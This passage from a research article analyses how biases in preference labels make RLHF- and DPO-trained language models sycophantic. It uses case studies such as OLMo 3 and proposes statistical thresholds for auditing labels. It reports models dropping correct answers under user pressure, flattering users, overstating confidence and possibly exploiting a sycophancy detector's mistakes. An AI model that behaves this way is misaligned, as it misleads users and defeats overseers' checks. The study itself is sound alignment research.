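These theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them perfectly. A real reward model might not learn a 2-point bias. Learning it lowers the average loss on mixed pairs by only 0.0008, from about 0.693, so if a developer stops training early, the model may not have learned it yet.

Shapira and colleagues offer a partial guarantee for imperfect reward models. Let ε be the average error in the model's predicted preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between c and 1 − c. The learned reward gap is then at least

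B − ε / (c(1 − c))

For a 2-point bias in every pair, B is 0.08. With c at 20%, the guarantee holds only if the predictions are within about 1.3 percentage points of the truth on average. This is demanding, so for small biases the theorem doesn't establish whether the reward model learns the gap, misses it or reverses it. The paper also gives an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards favour correction by 0.07. The preferences in that example are inconsistent in a way that no set of rewards can reproduce.

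Errors in the reward model can also make a gap too large. Xiao and colleagues say that reward models typically overfit their comparisons, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also suggest that β may partly recalibrate a faulty reward. At β = 0.1, though, that recalibration would cancel the amplification completely only if the learned gaps were a tenth of their true size.

Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models do favour agreement on many prompts where the user is wrong, as the next section describes. For such cases they derive the smallest correction that stops training from raising agreement, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of agreeing answers:

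penalty = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

For a uniform 2-point bias, the penalty is 0.08, the same as the reward gap. A developer can estimate m₁ and m₀ by scoring generated answers, without first detecting bias in the labels. But the scoring requires a detector that reliably recognises agreement with a false claim, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

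### Biases that cancel in the audit but not in the model

Opposite biases cancel in a pooled audit, but they need not cancel in the trained model. In HH-RLHF, for example, opposite biases about accepting the user's premise cancelled in the pooled audit. Suppose judges favour the agreeing answer 60–40 on half the prompts and the disagreeing answer 60–40 on the other half. Across all pairs with one agreeing and one disagreeing answer, the agreeing answer wins exactly 50% of the time, so δ is zero.

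A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt learns both preferences. At β = 0.1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, on the first half of the prompts and divided by the same factor on the second. Agreement rises from 20% to 93.5% on the first half and falls from 20% to 0.4% on the second, for an average of 47% across all prompts.

The average goes up because the agreement rate could rise much further from 20% than it could fall. If the model had started at 80%, the average would have dropped to 53%. If it had started at 50%, the average would have stayed the same, even though the model would agree almost always on half of the prompts and almost never on the other half.

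If the reward model cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the preferences cancel in its training as well, and agreement stays at 20%. If it partly distinguishes them and learns each preference at half strength in log-odds, equivalent to a split of about 55–45, average agreement rises to an intermediate 34%. Weaker optimisation also shrinks the effect. At β = 0.5, which matches the more plausible rise in reward, average agreement reaches only 23% even when the model has fully learned both preferences.

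Small opposing biases change the average much less. With biases of 2 points in each direction and β = 0.1, the model agrees with users on 36% of one half and 10% of the other, an average of 23%. The difference between the halves may still matter if, say, the model flatters users about their relationships and contradicts them about arithmetic.

In HH-RLHF, much of the opposition between the helpful and harmless parts may be desirable, since a model should go along with most ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. Whether opposing biases are a problem depends on which prompts they affect.

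A bias can also cancel out when an audit counts the wrong feature. Shapira and colleagues point out that judges may prefer the answer that agrees with the user, whether the user is for or against a policy. In a balanced dataset, an audit that counts how often each side wins would find an even split, but the reward model could still learn to favour whatever position the user holds.

### Training amplifies chance imbalances too

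Labels from unbiased judges still lean slightly one way by chance, with a standard error of 0.5/√n for n mixed pairs. Near 50%, log-odds change four times as fast as the share of wins, so the learned reward gap has a standard error of

4 × 0.5/√n = 2/√n

With 5,000 mixed pairs, the standard error is 0.028. At β = 0.1, a chance gap of that size toward agreement multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.28), or 1.33, which raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 25%. A gap of the same size in the other direction lowers it from 20% to 16%. At β = 0.01, a chance gap of one standard error would raise the rate to 81% or lower it to 1.5%, depending on its direction.

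An imbalance just below the significance threshold has a larger effect. With 5,000 mixed pairs, that imbalance is about 1.4 points, which raises agreement to 30% at β = 0.1. The auditor would report no significant bias, and the judges may have none, but the model would still learn from the imbalance in their labels.

Sampling error, like a real bias, does less damage if training stops far from the optimum. At β = 0.5, one standard error in 5,000 pairs moves agreement by less than 1 point. Overlap between agreement and other features increases the damage. If length and warmth predict half the variation in agreement, the learned reward for agreement is √2 times as uncertain, for the same reason that an adjusted audit needs twice as many pairs.

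More labels reduce chance imbalance, but slowly. To keep an imbalance of one standard error from changing the odds by more than 10%, a developer needs about 44,000 mixed pairs in the training data at β = 0.1 and about 4.4 million at β = 0.01.

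## Do biases measured in the labels predict how the trained model behaves?

Reward models pick up biases from their labels, and a reward model that favours agreement on a prompt pushes a chat model toward agreeing on that prompt. But an audit is informative only about the behaviour it measures, on the kinds of prompt it samples. In the clearest counterexample, an open model was trained on labels that strongly favoured correcting mistaken users, and it became more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

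### From the labels to the reward model

The most direct test is to add a known bias to the labels and see what the reward model learns. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with a list was labeled as preferred. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data but raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

Such a small addition would have been hard to detect in an audit. Suppose 30% of the original pairs were mixed, with a list in only one of the two answers, and the list answers won half the time. The extra pairs would raise the list answers' share of wins to 51.1%, and detecting that bias would take about 15,000 mixed pairs.

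The jump to 77.5% partly results from how researchers count preferences. They count a reward model as preferring whichever answer it scores higher, however small the difference. Suppose a reward model has learned the labels' 52–48 preference for agreement exactly, as a score bonus of 0.08. If two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, the agreeing one scores higher every time, and the measured preference is 100%. A high rate on matched pairs is therefore good evidence that the reward model learned a bias, but not that it amplified the bias.

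The same caution applies to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which compared people and models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions in a pair showed signs of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the same pairs.

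Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. To find the source of this difference, the team examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

A modest bias in labels can mislead a reward model, as happened with jargon. The training labels favoured jargon by 4.4 points, but people liked it less when it was the only difference between two answers. This gap probably arose because jargon in real data often accompanies other qualities. The reward models had learned to favour the jargon itself, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

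The five-feature average is misleading for sycophancy. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or slightly less often, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. General-purpose chat models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human annotators with an AI judge could therefore add a bias that an audit of the old human labels would not reveal.

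These figures concern flattery more than agreement with errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a sycophantic answer praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise and involves no false claim. The three judges also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Changing the labels also changed the reward models. When the team added training pairs in which the answer with the feature lost, the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. For sycophancy, the reward models had initially preferred the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected, and disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

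A bias against hedging also appears in both preference labels and reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured it in labels. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models by putting an expression of doubt in front of an otherwise identical answer. All five preferred a wrong answer without the doubt to the same answer with it, when a developer would want the reverse. However, four of the five learned from newer data than the labels in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

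*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found a related bias. Reward models gave answers higher scores when the researchers attached high confidence ratings to them, whether or not the answers were right. Chat models also overstated their confidence more after reinforcement learning than before.

Developers who try to remove a bias can introduce the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

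### From the reward model to the chat model

Shapira and colleagues tested the next step, from a reward model's scores to the answers a user would see. They started with factual questions where the user either adds a hint ("I think the answer is…") or sends a second message challenging the answer already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 answers, half when told to support the user and half when told to be accurate and correct any error. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

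The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so an average over all prompts could easily have hidden the minority on which they favoured agreement.

The theory predicts that optimisation will raise agreement on that minority and lower it on the rest. To test this, the team applied best-of-N to answers from a different chat model. As N grew, best-of-N selected the sycophantic answer more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others. A chat model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

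This is good evidence that a reward model's preference carries over from one set of answers to another. It is weaker evidence about label audits, because Shapira and colleagues measured the preference in the reward models rather than in the labels behind them. They acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may have changed the style of the answers, so the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging tone. Some prompts also had no factual answer, such as one where the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

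Optimisation can increase some forms of sycophancy and reduce others. Sharma and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they applied best-of-N sampling with the reward model used for Claude 2 and followed Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. Best-of-N produced less sycophantic answers when the text given to the reward model included an explicit request for truthful ones, so the ordinary scores had favoured sycophancy more than necessary. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and training did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had penalised it strongly.

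Mixed results are expected when labels favor both truthfulness and agreement with the user, as Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. When the user is wrong, the two preferences conflict, and the outcome depends on which is stronger for the kind of question in the test.

In a more recent experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an AI judge scored answers according to written rubrics, and sycophancy rose slightly, by 2.95 percentage points, after 1,000 training steps. As with online DPO, a developer can audit the judge and its rubrics before training, but not the labels.

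None of these experiments varied the size of a sycophancy bias in the labels and measured the trained chat model at each level. A developer therefore has evidence of which direction a bias pushes the model, but no measured curve to predict the model's behaviour from a δ of 2 points.

### A rise that the labels did not predict

The developers of the open model OLMo 3 7B published its preference data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses these to compare the labels with the change in the model's behaviour.

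The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. All 49 models it tested could answer these questions correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", without proposing another answer. The model counted as sycophantic if it switched to a wrong option. It did so in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

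The team then had an AI judge, Sonnet 5, grade all 259,786 preference pairs without knowing which answers had won. The user took a position in 33,123 of them. In 9,895 pairs, one answer agreed with that position and the other opposed it, and the agreeing answer won only 34.3% of the time. Split by whether the user was right, the results were:

| User's position | Mixed pairs | Won by the agreeing answer | δ, in points |
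|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% | +37.3 |
| Impossible to verify | 822 | 49.6% | −0.4 |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% | −39.4 |

(The judge did not place every position in one of these groups, so the rows do not add up to the total.)

By the standards of a label audit, this is an excellent result, because the labels reward agreement with users who are right and penalise agreement with users who are wrong. The audit was also large enough, since 9,895 pairs give a minimum detectable bias of 1.4 points if they are independent, and the measured bias was almost 16 points in the safe direction. More pairs would only have made the auditor more confident that the data were harmless.

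The audit missed the problem because the training data contain almost no examples of the behaviour that changed. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn. A search of those conversations found 11 pairs in which the user corrected the model on a matter of fact, and in all 11 both answers did what the user asked. An auditor therefore had no pairs to count in which one answer gave way to an unfounded objection and the other did not.

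### How clean labels could still teach the model to give way

Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, the developers used delta learning, which assumes that a larger model's answer is better than a much smaller model's. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared them. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 compared answers from a pool of 23 models.

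Suppose a pair contains one answer from each of the two Qwen models, and let C(A) and R(A) be the probabilities that the large and the small model would write answer A. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A is the chosen answer are

log[C(A)/R(A)] − log[C(B)/R(B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(C/R) as the reward, so the reward that best explains the labels measures how much more typical an answer is of the large model than of the small one. A model trained on such labels learns to answer more like the large model and less like the small one. The formula covers only prompts like those in the data, but a network that learns the difference from 125,000 pairs may well apply it to other kinds of prompts.

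The two Qwen teachers respond very differently to objections. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave up its correct answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. A model trained on the delta-learning pairs alone did so 35% of the time according to the paper's text, or 38.1% according to its results table. Both figures are well above either teacher's rate, which fits a method that amplifies differences. A model trained on the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged did so 21% of the time.

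If the data had included such objections, a hundred prompts of this kind would probably have been enough for an audit to find the bias. At the teachers' rates, and if their answers are independent, exactly one teacher would give way to the objection in about 14% of pairs, and its answer would be the chosen one in 96% of those pairs.

The team also reversed the labels, so that every answer from the small model became the chosen one. Trained on the same texts with these labels, the model gave way only 0.6% of the time. The labels' direction therefore matters, and the prompts and answers alone cannot explain the rise. But reversing the labels also lowered the model's accuracy on the whole of MMLU from 56% to 39%, partly because many answers ran past the length limit before stating a choice.

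The results were less clear with other teachers. The team predicted each trained model's rate from the logarithm of the ratio between its two teachers' rates, which explained about three-quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). Much of this fit depends on Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gives way, so the six pairs of teachers that include it lie at the extremes. Without those pairs, R² is only about 0.2 when recalculated from the published rates.

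Three pairs of teachers, each tried in both directions, illustrate the range. The model started at 12.5% in every case.

| Wrote the chosen answers (own rate) | Wrote the rejected answers (own rate) | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
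| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo-2 rows support the account, since the smaller model is more sycophantic and training toward the smaller model raised the rate. The last two rows contradict it, since Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet training toward Qwen3-14B doubled the rate and training toward Qwen3-4B roughly halved it. Some other difference between the stronger and weaker teachers' answers must also affect the rate. The teachers' own sycophancy probably explains part of the result, but a developer should not expect it to predict the result precisely.

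Results from a second model, Tülu 3 8B, also suggest that the source of the answers matters. Its developers had GPT compare answers from many models, and DPO on those labels lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on these answers raised the rate to 27%.

Methods other than DPO also produce the effect. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between good and bad answers took OLMo 3 to between 32% and 45%. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers, without using the rejected ones, took it to only 21%.

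### Why filtering did not help

If a few thousand bad pairs had caused the rise in sycophancy, a developer could remove them. Blank and colleagues tried two ways of finding such pairs. The first measures how DPO changed the model's activations on the test questions, then ranks each training pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected answers matches that change. Other researchers had previously eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing the top 30,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues removed as many as 60,000, and sycophancy did not fall.

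The second method ranks pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises a model's probability of giving the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Models trained on the 25,000 highest-ranked delta-learning pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random ones. There was no difference with OLMo 3's own training settings. The method did work on an older collection of preference data, so it can find a concentrated signal.

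Training on smaller random samples of the delta-learning data helps explain these failures. The rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, which is almost the full effect. If nearly every pair contributes a little, removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs leaves more than enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Two studies of the same model

Yang and colleagues also studied OLMo 3 7B and concluded that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. The model's scores rose on all three benchmarks after DPO, but by only 2 to 4 points, compared with 19 in the other study. These were three of the four increases they found in nine comparisons. Averaged over all nine, including the falls, the change was about 0.3 points.

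The two studies measure different behaviours. The first two rows of the table come from Blank and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

| What OLMo 3 7B does | Before DPO | After DPO | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects but names no alternative | 12.5% | 31.6% | +19.1 |
| Drops a correct answer when the user names a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | −0.8 |
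| Drops a correct answer when the user argues for a wrong one | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| Sides with an opinion the user has stated | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
| Validates the feelings of posters whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 74.0% | 87.6% | +13.6 |
| Accepts the same posters' framing of events | 87.7% | 70.5% | −17.2 |

The results agree more than the headlines suggest, since both studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. The test in the third row uses mathematics and medical questions, and the user always proposes a specific wrong answer, in some versions with an invented citation. The user also proposes a wrong option in the second row. The rates in both rows were already high before DPO and changed little. The large rise occurs only when the user objects without offering an alternative, a case that none of the three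 benchmarks tests.

Blank's experiments therefore establish that preference data can sharply raise one form of sycophancy even when the labels look clean. They don't show that preference training causes most sycophancy, and they cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yang's results still suggest that earlier training is the main source of the sycophancy the three benchmarks measure, at least in three small open models.

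However, these results do not show that preference labels are harmless. Preference training changed OLMo 3 considerably, but most of the change is not visible in its overall score on ELEPHANT, the social benchmark in Yang and colleagues' study. That score rose 4 points. It averages several measures, including emotional validation, which rose 13.6 points, but not acceptance of posters' framing, which fell 17.2 points.

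The label audit would have led a developer to expect that fall. The labels strongly favoured answers that opposed a false position, and after training on them the model challenged users' framing more often. The two behaviours are only loosely comparable, because a one-sided account of a family quarrel is not the same as a factual error. The audit could not have detected the rise in validation, because the judge was told not to count praise or a warm tone as agreement.

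Preference labels may also influence a model indirectly, through earlier training. Developers often fine-tune on answers written by other chat models, which have themselves been through preference training. Yang and colleagues note that they cannot trace this influence because the developers of those models do not publish their training recipes. OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, so even a slight bias in those examples could matter.

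Yang and colleagues also audited the data using each model's activations instead of a judge's reading of the text. They found a direction in the activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, and measured where chosen and rejected answers fall along it. Chosen answers scored slightly higher in the preference data of all three models, though the median difference between chosen and rejected answers was zero for OLMo 3. Yet only OLMo 3 became more likely to drop correct answers after preference training, while the other two became less likely to. The measure may partly reflect cheerful wording, since the highest-scoring datasets contain many words such as "glad" and "pleased".

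## What threshold should an audit use?

A developer should first decide how much more often the trained model can acceptably agree with users who are wrong, then set the threshold at the label bias that could cause that increase. The threshold should not depend on the number of available pairs, although that number determines whether an audit can enforce it.

### From an acceptable change to a margin

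Under the idealised formula for training, a bias of δ multiplies the odds of agreeing by about exp(4δ/β). If the developer allows those odds to rise by at most a factor K, the largest acceptable bias is

tolerance margin ≈ β × ln(K) / 4

Suppose a model goes along with 20% of users' false claims before preference training (odds of 1 to 4), and the developer would accept 33% afterward (odds of 1 to 2). Then K is 2, and at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × 0.693 / 4 = 0.0173, or 1.7 percentage points.

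The table gives the margin for three values of K and the number of mixed pairs a two-sided test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size.

| Allowed rise in the odds (K) | Agreement, starting from 20% | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 8.7 points (260 pairs) | 1.7 points (6,500) | 0.17 points (650,000) |
| 1.5 | 27% | 5.1 points (760) | 1.0 point (19,000) | 0.10 points (1.9 million) |
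| 1.2 | 23% | 2.3 points (3,800) | 0.46 points (94,000) | 0.046 points (9.4 million) |

The right K depends on how often the model already gives sycophantic answers. A developer who will accept 5 more such answers per hundred can allow a K of only 1.33 if the model starts at 20%, but 3.7 if it starts at 2%. At β = 0.1, these values of K correspond to margins of 0.7 and 3.3 points.

The formula behind these margins assumes a perfectly trained model. Real training at β = 0.1 may move the model only about as far as the exact solution for β = 0.5 would, so the margin for K = 2 could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8.7 points. No experiment has yet measured where in that range it falls. A developer who uses length-normalised DPO also has to convert β first. A margin covers only the behaviour in the audited pairs. The labels for OLMo 3 would meet every margin in the table, yet training on them made the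 model far more likely to give way to unfounded objections.

Some statistical advice takes the margin from the sample instead. Daniël Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. With 1,000 mixed pairs, that would give a margin of about 3.9 points. At β = 0.1, a bias of that size could raise agreement from 20% to 55%. A developer who audited fewer pairs would get an even looser standard.

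The European Medicines Agency rejects this approach for clinical trials. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because a trial of feasible size can meet it. Researchers who can meet only such a margin should admit that they cannot show what they set out to show.

*Relative Bias* (2025) compares language models with one another and derives its margin from the variation among baseline models. Such a margin can show that a model is unusual, but not how much bias is acceptable. If an audit of preference labels set its margin this way, a 5-point bias would look normal, because HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena both lean toward agreeable answers by almost 9 points.

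Drug regulators offer a better precedent. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2016) describes a trial of reteplase, a new drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, cut deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, or by at least 2.1 points after allowing for sampling error. The agency decided that reteplase must keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a rise in mortality of 1.05 points. It did, and the agency approved the drug. The margin was based on how many additional deaths doctors would tolerate, and it determined how large the trial had to be.

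Numerical limits exist for insurance prices too. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, base their test on tolerance thresholds from regulatory proposals. For preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recommend that developers audit and reweight the data by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the subject, but they don't give a numerical threshold. Shapira and colleagues set a limit on behaviour rather than labels. They require that training not raise agreement with false claims at all, which corresponds to K = 1 and a margin of zero.

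### What a pass should mean

A developer might pass any dataset in which the audit finds no significant bias. Community Alignment would pass under this rule. Its bias toward inappropriate agreement was about 0.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −2.2 to +3.0 points, which includes zero. This interval assumes that the three pairs from each four-way choice carry no more information than one pair.

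The same data do not rule out a harmful bias. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.6 points, well above the 1.7-point margin, and a bias of 2.6 points could raise agreement from 20% to 41% at β = 0.1. A developer who requires the upper limit to be below the margin would not pass this dataset. If all the pairs were independent, the upper limit would be about 1.7 points, and the figures are too rounded to tell whether that is below the margin.

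The first rule also makes it easier to pass biased labels by auditing fewer of them. If the true bias equals the 1.7-point margin, an audit finds no significant lean toward agreement 20% of the time with 6,500 mixed pairs, 81% with 1,000, and 95% with 100. Under the second rule, such labels pass only 5% of the time, whatever the size of the audit.

Statisticians call the second rule a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the bias is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and the labels pass only if the test rejects that hypothesis. An equivalence test uses both an upper and a lower margin, to show that an effect lies between them. Lakens explains that equivalence testing began in drug research, where companies wanted to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an existing one.

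He illustrates it with a psychology experiment in which people who had seen organic food judged moral questions more harshly. The original study had 21 people in each group. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 on a 7-point scale. The replicators had set their limit at 0.384 scale points, the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. An equivalence test rejected differences that large in either direction (p = 0.004), which is a much stronger result than failing to find a significant difference.

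For a label audit, the rule is to pass the labels if

estimated bias + 1.645 × 0.5/√n < margin

An 80% chance of passing takes

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² / (4 × (margin − δ)²) ≈ 1.55 / (margin − δ)²

mixed pairs, where δ is the true bias. If the true bias is zero, this is 1.55/margin², or about 5,150 pairs for the 1.7-point margin. If the true bias is half the margin, the labels are acceptable, but the distance to the margin is half as large and the audit needs four times as many pairs, about 20,600. As the true bias approaches the margin, the number grows without limit.

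Drug regulators usually apply a stricter 2.5% error rate, which raises the coefficient from 1.55 to 1.96. A developer who also wants to rule out an equally large bias against agreement needs about 2.14/margin² pairs when the true bias is zero, or 7,100 here.

Careless measurement is more dangerous under this rule than in an ordinary test for bias, where random errors make a real effect harder to find and so give the researcher a reason to reduce them. The FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, sloppy work can shrink the difference between two drugs and produce a false pass. Similarly, if a grader in a label audit reverses 10% of mixed pairs at random, a true bias of 2 points appears as 1.6, so a large enough audit would pass labels whose bias exceeds the 1.7-point margin. The auditor can allow for this by shrinking the margin in the same proportion, to 1.4 points, which raises the number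 of pairs needed from 5,150 to about 8,000.

The EMA asks researchers to show that their trial could have detected a difference, ideally by including a placebo group. An auditor could do something similar by adding pairs with a known bias and checking that the grader recovers it.

### Pass, fail and insufficient data

Labels that do not pass have not necessarily failed. The audit may simply have been too small, and the developer should treat that case differently from a proven excess. Huang and Hooker therefore use three outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient information. For a label audit with one margin, they would work as follows:

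- The labels pass if the whole 90% interval for the bias lies below the margin.
- They fail if the whole interval lies above it.
- If the interval contains the margin, the data are insufficient.

Each limit of a 90% interval has a 5% error rate. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a fuller version with a margin on each side of zero. It requires a 95% interval to conclude that an effect lies outside the margins, because a negligible effect could be mistaken for one beyond either margin. With a single margin, only one mistake is possible for any true bias, so a 90% interval is enough for both verdicts.

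They also warn against failing labels just because their bias differs significantly from zero and has not been shown to lie within the margin. An estimate of 1.5 points with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5 meets both conditions, but it is not good evidence that the bias exceeds 1.7 points.

Statistical significance alone is an even worse reason to fail a set of labels. With 100,000 mixed pairs, a 50.5% share of wins is highly significant, yet the upper limit on the bias is below 0.8 points. Huang and Hooker found a similar pattern when they tested 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted pricing factor stands in for race. With corrected standard errors, all 34 showed a statistically significant effect, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a substantial one.

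The table applies the three outcomes to inappropriate agreement in the data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, using a threshold that allows the odds to double. The intervals account only for sampling error.

| Dataset | Bias (90% interval), in points | Margin of 1.7 (β = 0.1) | Margin of 8.7 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7.9 (6.3 to 9.4) | Fail | Insufficient data |
| Chatbot Arena | 5.3 (3.7 to 6.9) | Fail | Pass |
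| Community Alignment | 0.4 (−1.8 to 2.6) | Insufficient data | Pass |

Every verdict changes with the margin. For these datasets, uncertainty about how far training moves the model matters more than sampling error.

After an inconclusive audit, an auditor would naturally grade more pairs. In an example from Isager and Fitzgerald, a company testing a sales tactic keeps collecting data until it reaches a conclusion. An auditor who does this has to plan for the repeated checks, because each one adds another chance of a wrong verdict. If there are no more pairs to grade, Lee's advice for comparisons between models applies equally well to labels. Lee recommends reporting that the study was underpowered and not presenting the result as evidence of no difference.

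An audit can also report the upper confidence limit, which is the tightest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test of what language models can report about their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant, so the researchers reported how large the effect could be. Readers can compare this limit with any margin, but the developer still has to choose a margin before deciding whether to train.

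### What the two errors cost

The 5% and 20% error rates in these calculations are conventions. The statistician Jerzy Neyman recommended in 1957 that researchers set the significance level to suit each problem (quoted in a blog post by Lakens, 2019). Researchers who use 5% by default are still making that decision, because the default implies a view of how serious each error is relative to the other (*A more rational alternative to blind usage of α = 0.05*, Journal of Ecology Blog, 2012).

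In a label audit, a false alarm leads the developer to relabel or discard good data. It may also lead to a harmful correction, such as a penalty on agreement that makes the model contradict users who are right. A miss lets a sycophantic model reach later tests or the public.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 mixed pairs and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the labels have a 2-point bias and a three-in-four chance that they have none. Relabelling unbiased data would waste $100,000, and training on the biased labels would cost $1 million more than relabelling them. All these figures are invented. The expected cost of a rule is then

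0.75 × $100,000 × false-alarm rate + 0.25 × $1,000,000 × miss rate

| Rule | Relabel if the estimate exceeds | False alarms | Misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided test for bias, 5% level | 1.39 points | 2.5% | 19% | $50,000 |
| One-sided test for bias, 5% level | 1.16 points | 5% | 12% | $33,000 |
| Upper limit must be below 2 points | 0.84 points | 12% | 5% | $21,000 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.70 points | 16% | 3% | $20,000 |

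The non-inferiority rule comes close to the lowest possible cost because it limits misses, which are the expensive mistake in this example. In the table, insufficient data counts as a reason to relabel. If a miss cost only as much as a false alarm, the best threshold would be about 1.3 points, with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, and the conventional test would be a sensible choice.

The calculation also gives the value of a larger audit. With 1,000 mixed pairs, the best possible rule has an expected cost of $61,000. Adding the other 4,000 pairs lowers that by about $41,000, so they are worth buying at up to $10 each.

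Maier and Lakens (2022), in *Justify Your Alpha*, recommend choosing the significance level this way, either to minimise the combined error rate or to balance the two errors. The software described in CRAN's *Justifying Alpha Levels for Hypothesis Tests* lets researchers enter how much more likely one hypothesis is than the other. For a label audit, both these odds and the harm from each error are guesses, so a developer should try several values and see whether the decision changes.

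The strength of evidence an audit needs also depends on its purpose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates certifying a violation from screening for one. A regulator certifying a violation needs strong evidence because a false accusation is harmful. For screening, the paper offers tests that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the threshold. A developer deciding whether to train on labels is screening, but one who wants a refund from a labelling contractor needs the stronger evidence.

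Auditors sometimes have good reasons to be lenient. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) presents a method to check whether collections of face images represent different groups equally. The method tends to miss imbalances, a tradeoff accepted out of concern that frequent false alarms would discourage people from using it.

### The case against strict margins

A strict margin on all agreement would reject labels for rewarding good answers. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the preference for agreeable answers was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A developer who forced that preference to zero in those cases would be training the model to disagree when it should agree.

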